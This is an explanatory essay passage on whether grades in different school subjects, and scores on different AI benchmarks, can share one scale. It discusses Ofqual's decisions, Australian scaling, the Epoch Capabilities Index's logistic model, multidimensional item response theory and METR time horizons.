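The science lobby group Score commissioned *Relative difficulty of examinations in different subjects* (Coe, Searle and colleagues, 2008), which compared exam results from 2006. The study applied five statistical methods to 33 A-level and 34 GCSE subjects, with data on nearly a million candidates, according to a BBC report archived by News Sniffer. On average across the five methods, general studies, an exam in broad general knowledge, was the hardest A level, followed by physics and chemistry. The easiest were film studies, photography, drama and art. Just over 1.5 grades separated the hardest from the easiest. At GCSE the range was about one grade, excluding a short course in IT.

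The five methods largely agreed with one another and with British studies going back to 1974, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the methods share most of their assumptions. At GCSE, Coe and colleagues also found that the difficulty of subjects differed between boys and girls, by enough to make them doubt that a subject has a single level of difficulty for all students.

### Ofqual's decisions

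In December 2015, Ofqual, the exam regulator, opened a public debate on whether to align grades across subjects. In *A policy position for Ofqual on inter-subject comparability*, Opposs (2016) advised its board against aligning grades across all subjects. In 2017, Ofqual announced that it would consider only exceptional cases.

The statistics rank general studies among the hardest A levels. Opposs found this hard to believe, since many universities don't consider it equal to other A levels, and he suspected that students put less work into it. Subject choice can also create apparent differences in difficulty. In *The effect of subject choice on the apparent relative difficulty of different subjects*, Bramley (2016) simulated 10,000 examinees whose grades in mathematics, physics, chemistry and art had almost identical distributions. Opposs concluded from this research that spurious differences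 can appear when students choose their subjects and some pairs of subjects have more closely correlated results than others.

Changing the grades would also have had drawbacks. Ofqual's Rasch study found that aligning subjects would substantially change the standard of work behind a grade in some subjects. And changing the grades might not have attracted more students to physics, as many scientists hoped it would. A-level biology was about as hard as physics by the Rasch measure, yet almost twice as many students took biology.

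Ofqual then examined six A levels whose teachers had complained of harsh grading: physics, chemistry, biology, French, German and Spanish. All six were harder than average on both of its main statistical measures, and only further mathematics was harder than physics on the Rasch measure. But Ofqual left their standards unchanged because no subject had a strong enough case overall (*Inter-subject comparability in A level sciences and modern foreign languages*, 2018). Besides the statistics, it wanted evidence that harsh grading did harm, that universities and examiners would accept a change, and that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.

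In 2019, Ofqual's *Inter-subject comparability in GCSE modern foreign languages* announced more generous grading in GCSE French and German to bring them into line with Spanish. Both had been consistently harder than other subjects, their entries had fallen sharply, and most examiners and teachers supported a change. Researchers had also compared pupils' work with the Common European Framework of Reference, which describes levels of skill in foreign languages. This gave Ofqual a shared standard of performance, which physics and art don't have.

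The pandemic delayed the change to GCSE French and German grading. Exam boards made it in 2023 and 2024, according to Ofqual's *Grading continues as normal this summer in England*. They also graded GCSE computer science more generously in 2024, but did so because its own standard had become stricter over the years. The share of German entries with a grade 7 or above (the top grades on the newer 1 to 9 scale) rose from 27.6% in 2023 to 34% in 2025, and the share in French rose from 26% to 29.7%. The Association for Language Learning cautions in its *Statement on 2025 GCSE results* (2025) that changes in who takes each language also affect these figures. The school leaders' union ASCL, in its *Comment on adjustments to GCSE grading standards*, welcomed the change but wants languages aligned with other core academic subjects too.

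### Australia's common rank

Australian universities select school leavers by a single rank, so admission authorities must put marks from different subjects on one scale. Western Australia introduced a method called average marks scaling in 1998. As Coe describes it, officials first standardise the marks in each subject. They then adjust the spread of those marks to match the spread of the same students' marks across all their subjects. Finally, they shift the marks until the subject's average equals those students' average scaled mark in everything they took. Students keep their order within each subject, but marks rise in subjects whose students do well elsewhere.

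In New South Wales, scaling produces the Australian Tertiary Admission Rank (ATAR). It gives a student's position relative to other students, and the state calculates it only for university selection, according to the Universities Admissions Centre (2025). Two students with the same ATAR may therefore have no knowledge in common. The tutoring firm KIS Academics explains in *How Do NESA and UAC Scaling Actually Work?* that an ATAR of 80 means doing at least as well as 80% of everyone who started Year 7 in the same year, including those who later left school.

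Even this limited claim is hard to explain to the public. In a commentary on Coe's chapter, Iasonas Lamprianou describes Australian students trying to avoid subjects whose marks they believe officials scale down. In Cyprus, which also scales marks, chemistry had that reputation and lost 70% of its students between 2001 and 2006.

### Do the gaps measure difficulty?

In 1994, Carol Fitz-Gibbon and Luke Vincent reported that mathematics and science A levels were severely graded, meaning only that students got lower grades in them than would be statistically expected. Critics usually took difficulty to mean the level of knowledge and skill an exam demands. Harvey Goldstein and Michael Cresswell objected that examiners could make a spelling test statistically as hard as a degree in English, but nobody would think the two equivalent. Newton (1997), in *Measuring comparability of standards between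 subjects*, likewise concluded that relying on statistical comparisons between subjects was a mistake.

Who takes a subject can make it look easy or hard. Many of the pupils who take GCSE Urdu are native speakers, who do better in it than in their other subjects, so the exam looks easy, though it would be hard for a beginner. In an example from Alastair Pollitt, five pupils have equal general ability, but those who take English and economics are especially good at them, while those who take mathematics are relatively weak at it. Mathematics then looks harder than the other subjects even if the examiners are equally strict.

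Defenders of the methods can reply that critics have seldom shown that teaching or motivation differs between subjects in the way they suggest. Coe found one exception, a 1982 study in which the subjects that looked hardest were also the least popular. But pupils may dislike a subject because they get bad grades in it.

Evidence from other countries doesn't settle the matter either. Scotland, New Zealand and South Africa show much the same pattern as England, which could mean that the same subjects are hard everywhere or that the same kinds of pupils choose them. In Singapore, where students also take A levels, Pollitt found mathematics relatively easy and business studies relatively hard, which he attributed to differences in subject choice, ability and motivation.

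The pandemic provides some evidence that grading also affects the gaps between subjects. Ofqual's *An investigation of inter-subject comparability in GCSEs and A levels* found that Rasch difficulties varied noticeably less between subjects in 2020 and 2021 than in 2019, and suggests that this is probably because grading was done very differently in those two years. If so, the usual gaps can't be due entirely to which students take each subject.

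### Equal in what respect?

Newton later changed his mind about whether such comparisons could make sense. According to Ofqual, he argues that anyone comparing two subjects must first name a *linking construct*, something that students' results in both subjects indicate. Without one, a claim such as "physics is harder than French" has no definite meaning. The construct might be shared knowledge, a shared cause of success or the ability to predict some later result.

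If the construct is general aptitude for learning, a B in physics equals a B in French when both indicate the same aptitude. Coe shows where this is useful. Over ten years, A-level students got 0.9 grades higher in psychology than comparable students got in chemistry. A history tutor choosing between a psychology student and a chemistry student with the same grade could reasonably favour the chemistry student. Better teaching or more enthusiasm may explain the higher psychology grades, but neither would necessarily help those students in history.

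Scaling grades by aptitude leaves out much of what people expect grades to reward. If art students as a group worked harder than business students of equal aptitude, scaling would, by design, remove the advantage their work earned. If students do badly in general studies because they don't try, a B in it indicates more aptitude than a B in most subjects, so scaling would also make that B count for more.

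If the construct is usefulness for selection, two grades are equal when the students who hold them are equally likely to succeed at university. Researchers can check this against degree results, but the answer may depend on the degree subject. Suppose 70% of engineering students with a B in physics get a good degree, compared with 50% of those with a B in French, while among history students the figures are 55% and 65%. The physics grade would then be worth more than the French grade for admission to engineering, but less for admission to history. An admission rank that uses one scale for every course has to average over such differences.

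### Models instead of pupils

AI models don't choose their subjects, so the problem of the missing physics and media studies pupils need not arise. When every model has taken every benchmark, Kelly's method just adds points to or subtracts points from each benchmark's scores until all the benchmarks have the same average.

Developers train models more on some domains than on others, much as schools may teach some subjects better. Whether a comparison should correct for this depends on the linking construct, the attribute being compared. Someone studying how well a model learns in general might want to remove the effect of extra training in programming. But that training has to count in full if the aim is to find out what the model can do, or what harm it could cause, because the resulting ability is real.

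Suppose models average 70% on a programming benchmark and 50% on a biology benchmark, and one model scores 80% and 60%. Kelly's method treats programming as 20 points easier, so it rates this model as equally capable in both domains. Developers then train all their models more on programming, which raises the average to 85% and this model's score to 95%, while the biology scores stay the same. The method now treats programming as 35 points easier and still rates the model as equally capable in both, although the model can solve programming problems it couldn't solve before.

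## Can one statistical scale hold every AI benchmark?

Any AI model could take every benchmark, but testers run each model on only a few. There is little point in giving a weak model a test on which it would score 0%, or a strong model one on which it would score 100%, so models from different years often have no benchmark in common. The research group Epoch AI combines these scattered results in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which gives each model a single number. The index treats each benchmark as an item in one large test, much as a similar approach does with school exams. It uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

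### Capability, difficulty and slope

The index is based on the S-shaped curve in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. In full, the equation for the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is the benchmark's slope, and σ is the logistic function. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and its score should approach 100% as its capability rises above that difficulty.

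The slope reflects how much the questions in a benchmark vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them, so the slope is steep. If they range from trivial to nearly impossible, scores rise slowly over a wide range of capability. The Rasch model, which Ofqual used for school exams, has no such slope.

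Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the index's scale. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. WeirdML, which tests whether models can write machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08. A model's capability has to rise by about 13 points to lift its expected score on ARC-AGI from 20% to 80%, and by about 35 points to do the same on WeirdML.

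### How shared models link benchmarks

A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that best reproduce the known scores. A small invented example shows why this can work even when two models have no test in common.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Model P scores 73% on it, which puts P's capability at 1, and model Q scores 88%, which puts Q's at 2. On a hard benchmark, P scores 27% and Q scores 50%. A score of 50% means that a benchmark's difficulty equals the model's capability, so the hard benchmark's difficulty is 2. P's capability is one unit below that, and its score of 27% fits a slope of 1.

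Model R has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 73%, so its capability is 3. Model S has taken only the easy benchmark and scored 50%, so its capability is 0. R is therefore three units above S, and we can predict that R would score 95% on the easy benchmark.

This is the common-anchor design from educational testing, with shared test-takers instead of shared questions, and it has the same weakness. The prediction for R assumes that the two benchmarks relate to each other in the same way for R as for P and Q. If P and Q were general models and R was trained only on the kind of problem in the hard benchmark, R might score well below 95% on the easy one.

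Scores near 0% or 100% contribute little to such links because models with widely different capabilities can get them. Epoch AI therefore includes a model in the index only if at least four of its scores, after adjusting for things like guessing, are between 10% and 90%.

### An arbitrary zero and unit

The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves all the differences C − D unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. They also stay the same if we multiply every capability and difficulty by 10 and divide every slope by 10.

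Someone therefore has to choose a zero and a unit. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gave WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. GPT-5 scored 2.65 on that scale. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and those two values fix the scale for every other number.

Ratios between scores on this scale are meaningless, as they are for Celsius temperatures. GPT-5's score is 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but that doesn't make it 15% more capable. Gaps between scores can be compared. If a later model scores 170, it is as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and those two gaps would still be equal if Epoch had used a different pair of numbers to set the scale.

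The equation also seems to solve the problem of separate scales for separate domains. When mathematics and biology each had their own scale, doubling all the biology numbers was allowed and could reverse a comparison between the two domains. In the ECI's equation, doubling only the difficulties of the biology benchmarks would make the predicted scores wrong. Mathematics and biology share a zero and a unit because the same number C appears in both predictions. Whether that is justified depends on whether models have a single capability that determines their scores in both domains.

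### What a match between two scores asserts

Take a model with a capability of 1. A mathematics benchmark has a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1, and a biology benchmark has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 2. The model's expected scores are

- mathematics: σ(1 × (1 − 1)) = σ(0) = 50%
- biology: σ(2 × (1 − 0)) = σ(2) = 88%.

So 50% on the mathematics benchmark and 88% on the biology benchmark both indicate a capability of 1. We can convert any other mathematics score in the same way, by working out the capability that would produce it and then the biology score that this capability would produce:

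| Mathematics score | Capability | Matching biology score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.20 | 8% |
| 20% | −0.39 | 32% |
| 50% | 1.00 | 88% |
| 80% | 2.39 | 99% |

The table implies more than a concordance, which only matches ranks. The ECI's equation treats both scores as the product of one capability, so it implies that every model with 50% in mathematics should get about 88% in biology, apart from random error.

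"Difficulty" here means difficulty for the AI models in the data, so the match doesn't imply that answering half of the mathematics questions is as great an achievement as answering 88% of the biology questions. As with Kelly's method for school exams, if all developers train their models more on biology, the biology benchmark will count as easier, and 50% in mathematics will match a higher biology score.

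A specialised model's scores on different benchmarks can indicate different capabilities. Suppose a model trained mainly for mathematics scores 88% on the mathematics benchmark, which indicates a capability of 3, and 50% on the biology benchmark, which indicates a capability of 0. The equation allows only one capability value per model, so the fitted value has to be a compromise between the two.

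That compromise depends heavily on the fitting method. Least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors in the scores, gives a capability of about 2.7. At that level the model should score 85% in mathematics and over 99% in biology, so the poor biology result has little effect on the estimate. Maximum likelihood, which finds the capability that makes the observed right and wrong answers most probable, gives about 0.5 if the two benchmarks have equally many questions. At that level the model should score about 39% in mathematics and 75% in biology. Neither number describes the specialist well, and a general model with a completely different pattern of scores could receive either one.

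With dozens of benchmarks instead of two, the fitting method matters less for most models, but Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may still get low index scores despite being very capable in their own domain.

### How well the equation fits

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 scores there would have been if every model had been tested on every benchmark. Some scores came from Epoch's own tests, which use a consistent set-up, and others came from outside sources that often used different scaffolds for different models.

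The equation predicted scores fairly well, explaining on average 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 81% on those with more than 40. Its ranking of models also matched most users' impressions, with GPT-5 above o3 and o3 above GPT-4o.

But the errors weren't all random. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and several did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests image interpretation. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse on SWE-bench Verified. The paper treats this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrated on programming and Google DeepMind on tasks with images. So for these models, the equation is off in a predictable direction when it matches programming scores to image scores.

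The paper estimated from the fitted capabilities that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the difference between GPT-4.5, at 2.09, and GPT-5. The ten best models were within about 0.2 units of one another, which is less than five months of progress at that rate.

These units mean little by themselves, so the paper also related them to time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. Capability explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon, and a gain of 0.55 units corresponded to a time horizon that doubled every four or five months. The paper calls such interpretations fairly speculative.

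### The index in late 2026

Epoch still uses the same equation but now fits it differently. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) announced a version that estimates a range of plausible values for each capability instead of a single best value, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place in October 2026 with a score of 169. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 168, and Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 in November. That was higher than they would have expected from the trend for earlier reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering).

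Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, which came out about 15 months earlier, so the record rose by about 19 points a year. The older estimate of 0.55 units a year is roughly 13 to 16 points, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet we use to convert the units. Progress on the index has probably sped up, though the two figures come from different benchmarks and fitting methods.

A model's number can also change after its release. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* put Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164, respectively three and two points lower than the October figures. Epoch fits all the data jointly, so new results for some models can change the numbers of others whose benchmark scores have not changed.

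A high score on the index doesn't guarantee good work on tasks outside it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave tasks from Epoch's own work to six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on the index. None of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Separate numbers for mathematics, programming and cybersecurity

Epoch also publishes single-domain versions of the index, which seem to allow comparisons across domains. Lee reported a Math ECI of 170 for GPT-6 Astra, a record at the time, and a software engineering ECI of 164, below Fable 5.1's 167. From these scores, Astra appears to be better at mathematics than at software engineering.

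Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* re-estimates a model's capability from its scores in one domain, keeping the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index. A model with a Math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as we would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160, and less well on other benchmarks.

Astra's 170 and 164 therefore compare it with the usual pattern among AI models. Its mathematics scores are typical of a stronger model than its programming scores are. Someone choosing between Astra and Fable 5.1 for a programming project could use this information. But it doesn't follow that Astra can do harder mathematics than programming in any sense a mathematician or programmer would recognise. If every model were brilliant at programming and mediocre at mathematics, a model with slightly better mathematics than its rivals could still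 get a higher number in mathematics than in programming.

The domain versions can't be used to tell which domain is improving faster, either. Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If GPT-5 were a huge advance in mathematics and a small one in programming, the gap between the two models would still be 20 points in both. One-off jumps by particular models are still visible, and so are cases where a family of models goes from weak to strong in a domain relative to its rivals.

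The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch added 34 and fitted the equation again. In October, Opus 5.5 and Astra both had a Cyber ECI of 171, while GLM-5.3, the best model with publicly downloadable weights, had 160. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. Astra's scores of 171 in cybersecurity and 170 in mathematics mean only that it stood about equally high among AI models in both. The scores don't show whether its cybersecurity skills are as useful, or as dangerous, as its mathematical ones.

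### Does the curve create the gaps?

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. If that is right, the index is an interval scale, and we can use it to tell whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

The objection is that the equal gaps come from the choice of the logistic curve, not from the data. We can see this by rewriting the equation. Let x = e^C and d = e^D. On a benchmark with a slope of 1,

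σ(C − D) = x / (x + d).

(For other slopes, raise x and d to the power α.) The formula on the right is just as simple and predicts exactly the same score for every model on every benchmark, but it gives different gaps between the models. Suppose the best model has a C of 1 this year, 2 next year and 3 the year after. Progress is then steady when measured by C but exponential when measured by x, which rises from 2.7 to 7.4 to 20.1. No benchmark result could show which is the true measure of capability, because both formulas always predict the same scores.

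The data settle even less than this choice between C and x suggests. If each benchmark could have a curve of any shape, as long as scores rise with capability, we could stretch or squeeze any part of the capability scale and adjust the curves to match. The data would then fix only the order of the models. To determine the sizes of the gaps between models, we have to assume that every benchmark has the same logistic curve, apart from its position and slope. Under this assumption, for instance, going from 50% to 73% on a benchmark takes the same gain in capability as going from 88% to 95% on it.

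The equation may not fit scores near the top of a benchmark. If a benchmark's answer key is wrong on 5% of the questions, a perfect model will score about 95%. With a slope of 1, the equation will place that model about three units above the benchmark's difficulty, however capable it really is. Other benchmarks may contain a few questions far harder than the rest, so the last few percent take much longer to gain than the equation predicts.

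Scores of exactly 100% cause a related problem, because no finite capability produces a perfect score on the logistic curve. With a slope of 1, an expected score of 99% requires a capability 4.6 units above the benchmark's difficulty, 99.9% requires 6.9 and 99.99% requires 9.2. Epoch replaces perfect scores with 99.9% before fitting the equation. That cutoff is a convention, and Tim H (2026) found that the choice affects the results in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

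A defender of the scale could answer that differences between scores have a meaning in terms of odds. A model that answers 50% of questions correctly has 1 to 1 odds of success. In the Rasch model, a gain of one unit multiplies the odds of success by e, about 2.7, on every item and for every test-taker. This is a good reason to prefer C to an arbitrarily stretched version of it.

But the defence works fully only if all benchmarks have the same slope, and the ECI's benchmarks don't. Ten points on the index multiply a model's odds of answering correctly by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8.2 on ARC-AGI. If Epoch built an index from benchmarks with nearly equal slopes, ten points would mean nearly the same on each. Even so, the scale would only measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. Doubling those odds in mathematics needn't improve a model as a mathematician by as much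 as doubling them in biology improves it as a biologist.

Epoch AI concedes part of this, noting that other things we care about may not rise linearly with the index. When the index was launched, for example, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, so linear growth in the index meant exponential growth in the time horizon. A steady rise in the index therefore need not mean a steady rise in usefulness or risk. The claim that equal gains are equally impressive still needs a way of judging impressiveness that doesn't rely on the curve.

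The objection weakens claims about the gaps between models more than claims about their ranking. Replacing C with x never changes which model is ahead. Choosing a different curve might reverse the order of two models that are close together, but it would be surprising if it put GPT-4 above GPT-5.

### Benchmarks made for current models

Another difficulty is that the benchmarks change over time. A benchmark is of little use if all models score 0% or all score 100%, so people design new ones to separate the current models. New benchmarks also tend to test whatever the newest models are supposed to be good at, which since 2024 has largely been mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning.

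Adding difficult benchmarks can change what the index measures. If half of the new ones test programming, the general capability score at the top of the scale largely reflects programming ability. A model that is especially good at programming will rise faster than it would with a different mix of new tests. Among older and weaker models, the score may depend more on factual knowledge. Ten-point gains at different heights on the scale could therefore reflect improvements in different abilities.

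New benchmarks may also separate models more sharply, for example if their tasks have many steps. A model that completes each step correctly 90% of the time will complete a ten-step task about 35% of the time, while a model that is correct 95% of the time on each step will complete it about 60% of the time.

In principle the slope corrects for this, since a benchmark that separates models sharply gets a steep slope. But estimating the slope requires enough models with scores on both old and new benchmarks, and there are often few. The fitting procedure also pulls unusual slopes towards more typical values, to limit the influence of a few odd results. Suppose the right slope for a new benchmark is 2 and the estimate is 1.5. A true gain of one unit will then look like a gain of 1.33 units, and steady progress will seem to accelerate when the new benchmark comes into use.

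AI progress appears to have accelerated. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the rate of progress nearly doubled in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Its method isn't very reliable, since it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on simulated data that had none. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, and an index made from several mathematics benchmarks. On those three, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models.

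The three measures that show acceleration all combine easier and harder sets of tasks. If the harder sets separate models more sharply, all three could show the same false acceleration, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would normally be. The fourth measure comes from a single benchmark, WeirdML, and shows no acceleration. Epoch offers a different explanation for the WeirdML result, which is that models get only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated on training for such conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

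I don't think the published results can distinguish between these explanations, and both may be partly right. Epoch also says that the three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where training is easier because computers can check answers automatically. So even if the acceleration is real, it may not extend to biology.

### How much do benchmarks agree?

A single scale assumes that one number can reasonably summarize a model's ability. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* provide evidence for this by comparing how different benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories.

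These correlations are high enough to show that models good at one thing are usually good at others. They are still well below the standard that Dorans proposed for a concordance between two admission tests, which requires a correlation of about 0.87. By his formula, a correlation of 0.68 removes only 27% of the uncertainty about a model's score on the other benchmark. Even 0.79 removes only 39%. (The formula is for ordinary correlations and these are rank correlations, so the percentages are approximate.)

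The correlations also depend on the range of models compared. If a comparison includes models from 2019 and from 2025, the 2025 models will score higher on nearly every benchmark, so the correlation will be high whatever the benchmarks measure. Rankings differ more between benchmarks when the models were released within a few months of each other, and those are the models people most often want to compare.

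Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* extended the analysis with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of the remaining variation, and so on.

The first component captured about half of the variation. All the benchmarks had positive and fairly similar weights, from 0.19 for the hardest level of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A model scores high on this component by doing well on nearly all the benchmarks, so the component can reasonably be called general capability.

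The second component was much smaller and only just distinguishable from noise. Benchmarks of computer use and office tasks had positive weights, such as 0.42 for The Agent Company and 0.35 for OSWorld. Tests of video, visual physics and very hard mathematics had negative weights, such as −0.35 for VideoMME. The five highest scorers on this component were all Claude models, and GPT-5 scored lowest, hence the name "Claudiness". The remaining components looked like noise.

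Epoch filled in missing scores using the scores of similar models. The result depends somewhat on this method, which may make the data look more orderly than they are.

Earlier studies of language models had also found a strong general factor, but disagreed about whether it was enough to explain the results. *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023) analysed results from more than a thousand models and found that one factor accounted for 85% of the variation. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors explained the results better: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Both studies predate reasoning models and most of today's benchmarks.

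### Why is there a general factor?

Epoch's analysis of Claudiness offers two explanations for the large first component. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can only improve performance on all of them together. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and developers have to work on each one. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do everything and companies pay for the work on every ability.

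Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but a match between scores in different domains means something different in each. In the deep world, a model that scores 50% in mathematics and 88% in biology has one real property that both tests measure, so calling it equally capable in both is roughly like saying that two thermometers show the same temperature. In the contingent world, the two scores correspond because of how companies have divided their budgets, and the match will change if they start to spend more on biology.

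The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo was better than any human at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict text, yet beat specialised systems at many tasks they hadn't been trained for. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. It considers developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries stronger evidence, though not conclusive.

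A better test would give models a kind of task that was absent from all their training data. If the general factor predicted their scores on it, that would be evidence for the deep world. But outsiders don't know what the training data contain, so they can't tell which tasks are new to the models.

### More than one axis

If one number isn't enough, the obvious remedy is to give each model several. Multidimensional item response theory does this. With two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, the equation becomes

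score(m, b) = σ(a_b1 θ_m1 + a_b2 θ_m2 − d_b).

The numbers a_b1 and a_b2 are the benchmark's *loadings*, which determine how much each ability counts towards its score, and d_b represents its difficulty.

This equation can reproduce the mathematics specialist's actual scores. Let θ₁ be mathematical ability and θ₂ biological ability. The mathematics benchmark has loadings of 1 and 0 and a d of 1, while the biology benchmark has loadings of 0 and 2 and a d of 0. A specialist with abilities of 3 and 0 then has predicted scores of σ(3 − 1) = 88% in mathematics and σ(0) = 50% in biology. The general model, with abilities of 1 and 1, still has predicted scores of 50% and 88%.

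We cannot conclude from the specialist's abilities, 3 in mathematics and 0 in biology, that it is more capable in mathematics, because the two abilities now have separate zeros and units. Suppose we add 5 to every model's biological ability and raise the biology benchmark's d from 0 to 10. The specialist's expected biology score is σ(2 × 5 − 10) = σ(0), still 50%, and every other prediction is also unchanged. But its abilities become 3 in mathematics and 5 in biology, which reverses the comparison.

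Comparisons between domains have a definite meaning on a single axis, but they are wrong about specialist models. Adding axes makes it possible to describe those models correctly, but comparisons between domains then no longer have a definite meaning.

A benchmark that needs both mathematics and biology restores a little comparability between the two abilities. Suppose a benchmark tests how well models analyse genetic data, with a loading of 1 on mathematics and 2 on biology. A model that is two units weaker in mathematics can then make up for it by being one unit stronger in biology. This gives an exchange rate between gains in the two abilities, but it doesn't set a common zero, so we still can't say that a given level of mathematics equals a given level of biology. Another mixed benchmark may also have a different rate.

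Researchers also have some choice in what the axes are. They could replace mathematics and biology with the sum of the two abilities and the difference between them, and with suitable loadings the predictions would be identical. They therefore need further assumptions to settle on one set of axes, such as that no loading is negative.

A four-axis extension of the ECI from August 2026, which also includes human test-takers, shows how much these assumptions matter in practice. Its axes are abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks, and older question-and-answer tests. It predicted left-out scores much better than a single axis did. But only 6% of the possible scores were available, about six per test-taker, and at first repeated runs of the same calculation produced different axes. The runs produced the same axes only after the researchers added assumptions about which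 groups of people are more skilled than others and how new models usually compare with their predecessors. Even then, four out of ten runs placed some test-takers differently on the long-task axis.

No leading model had taken the eight benchmarks that most clearly define the axis for older tests, so the positions of those models on that axis came from the assumptions. If a new model had the same value on this axis as on the science axis, we would learn very little from the match.

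Because each axis has its own zero and unit, researchers usually standardise each one by setting the tested models' average to 0 and their standard deviation to 1. A model with a value of 2 on two axes is then two standard deviations above the tested models' average on both.

The specialist's original abilities were 3 in mathematics and 0 in biology. If the models in the data average 1 in mathematics, with a standard deviation of 1, and −1 in biology, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the specialist has a standardised value of 2 in both subjects and seems equally capable in each. If several companies then release models that are strong in biology, the biology average might rise to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. The specialist would then have a value of 2 in mathematics and 0 in biology, although it would still answer the same questions correctly.

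## Is the time a task takes a person a common unit of difficulty?

When mathematics and biology have separate axes, AI models' scores can't put the two on a common scale, but human working time might. A minute is the same length whether someone spends it on a proof or a gene sequence, so the unit can't be changed for biology without also changing it for mathematics. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, introduced this unit in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025).

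### How testers estimate a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. AI models then attempt the same tasks several times each. For each model, METR fits the curve

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)).

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's time horizon, β is a slope, and σ is the logistic function, which the Epoch Capabilities Index also uses. The model has a 50% chance of success when t equals h. Each doubling of the task's length divides the odds of success by e^β, which is about 1.8 if β is 0.6. A model with that slope and a one-hour horizon should complete 77% of 15-minute tasks, 65% of half-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

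Unlike Epoch, which estimates difficulty from the AI models' own scores, METR gets it from people with a stopwatch.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model's even chance of success at that length is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time predicts its average success much better than its success on a particular task.

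### Nine benchmarks in 2025

METR's first time horizons covered only software and research tasks. In July 2025, its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to nine existing benchmarks, mostly using scores that others had published.

When a benchmark had results for single tasks or for groups of easy and hard ones, METR could estimate both the horizon and the slope. Many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to estimate both. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own software tasks, and searched for the horizon at which the average predicted success rate matched the actual score. For multiple-choice tests, it also allowed for lucky guesses.

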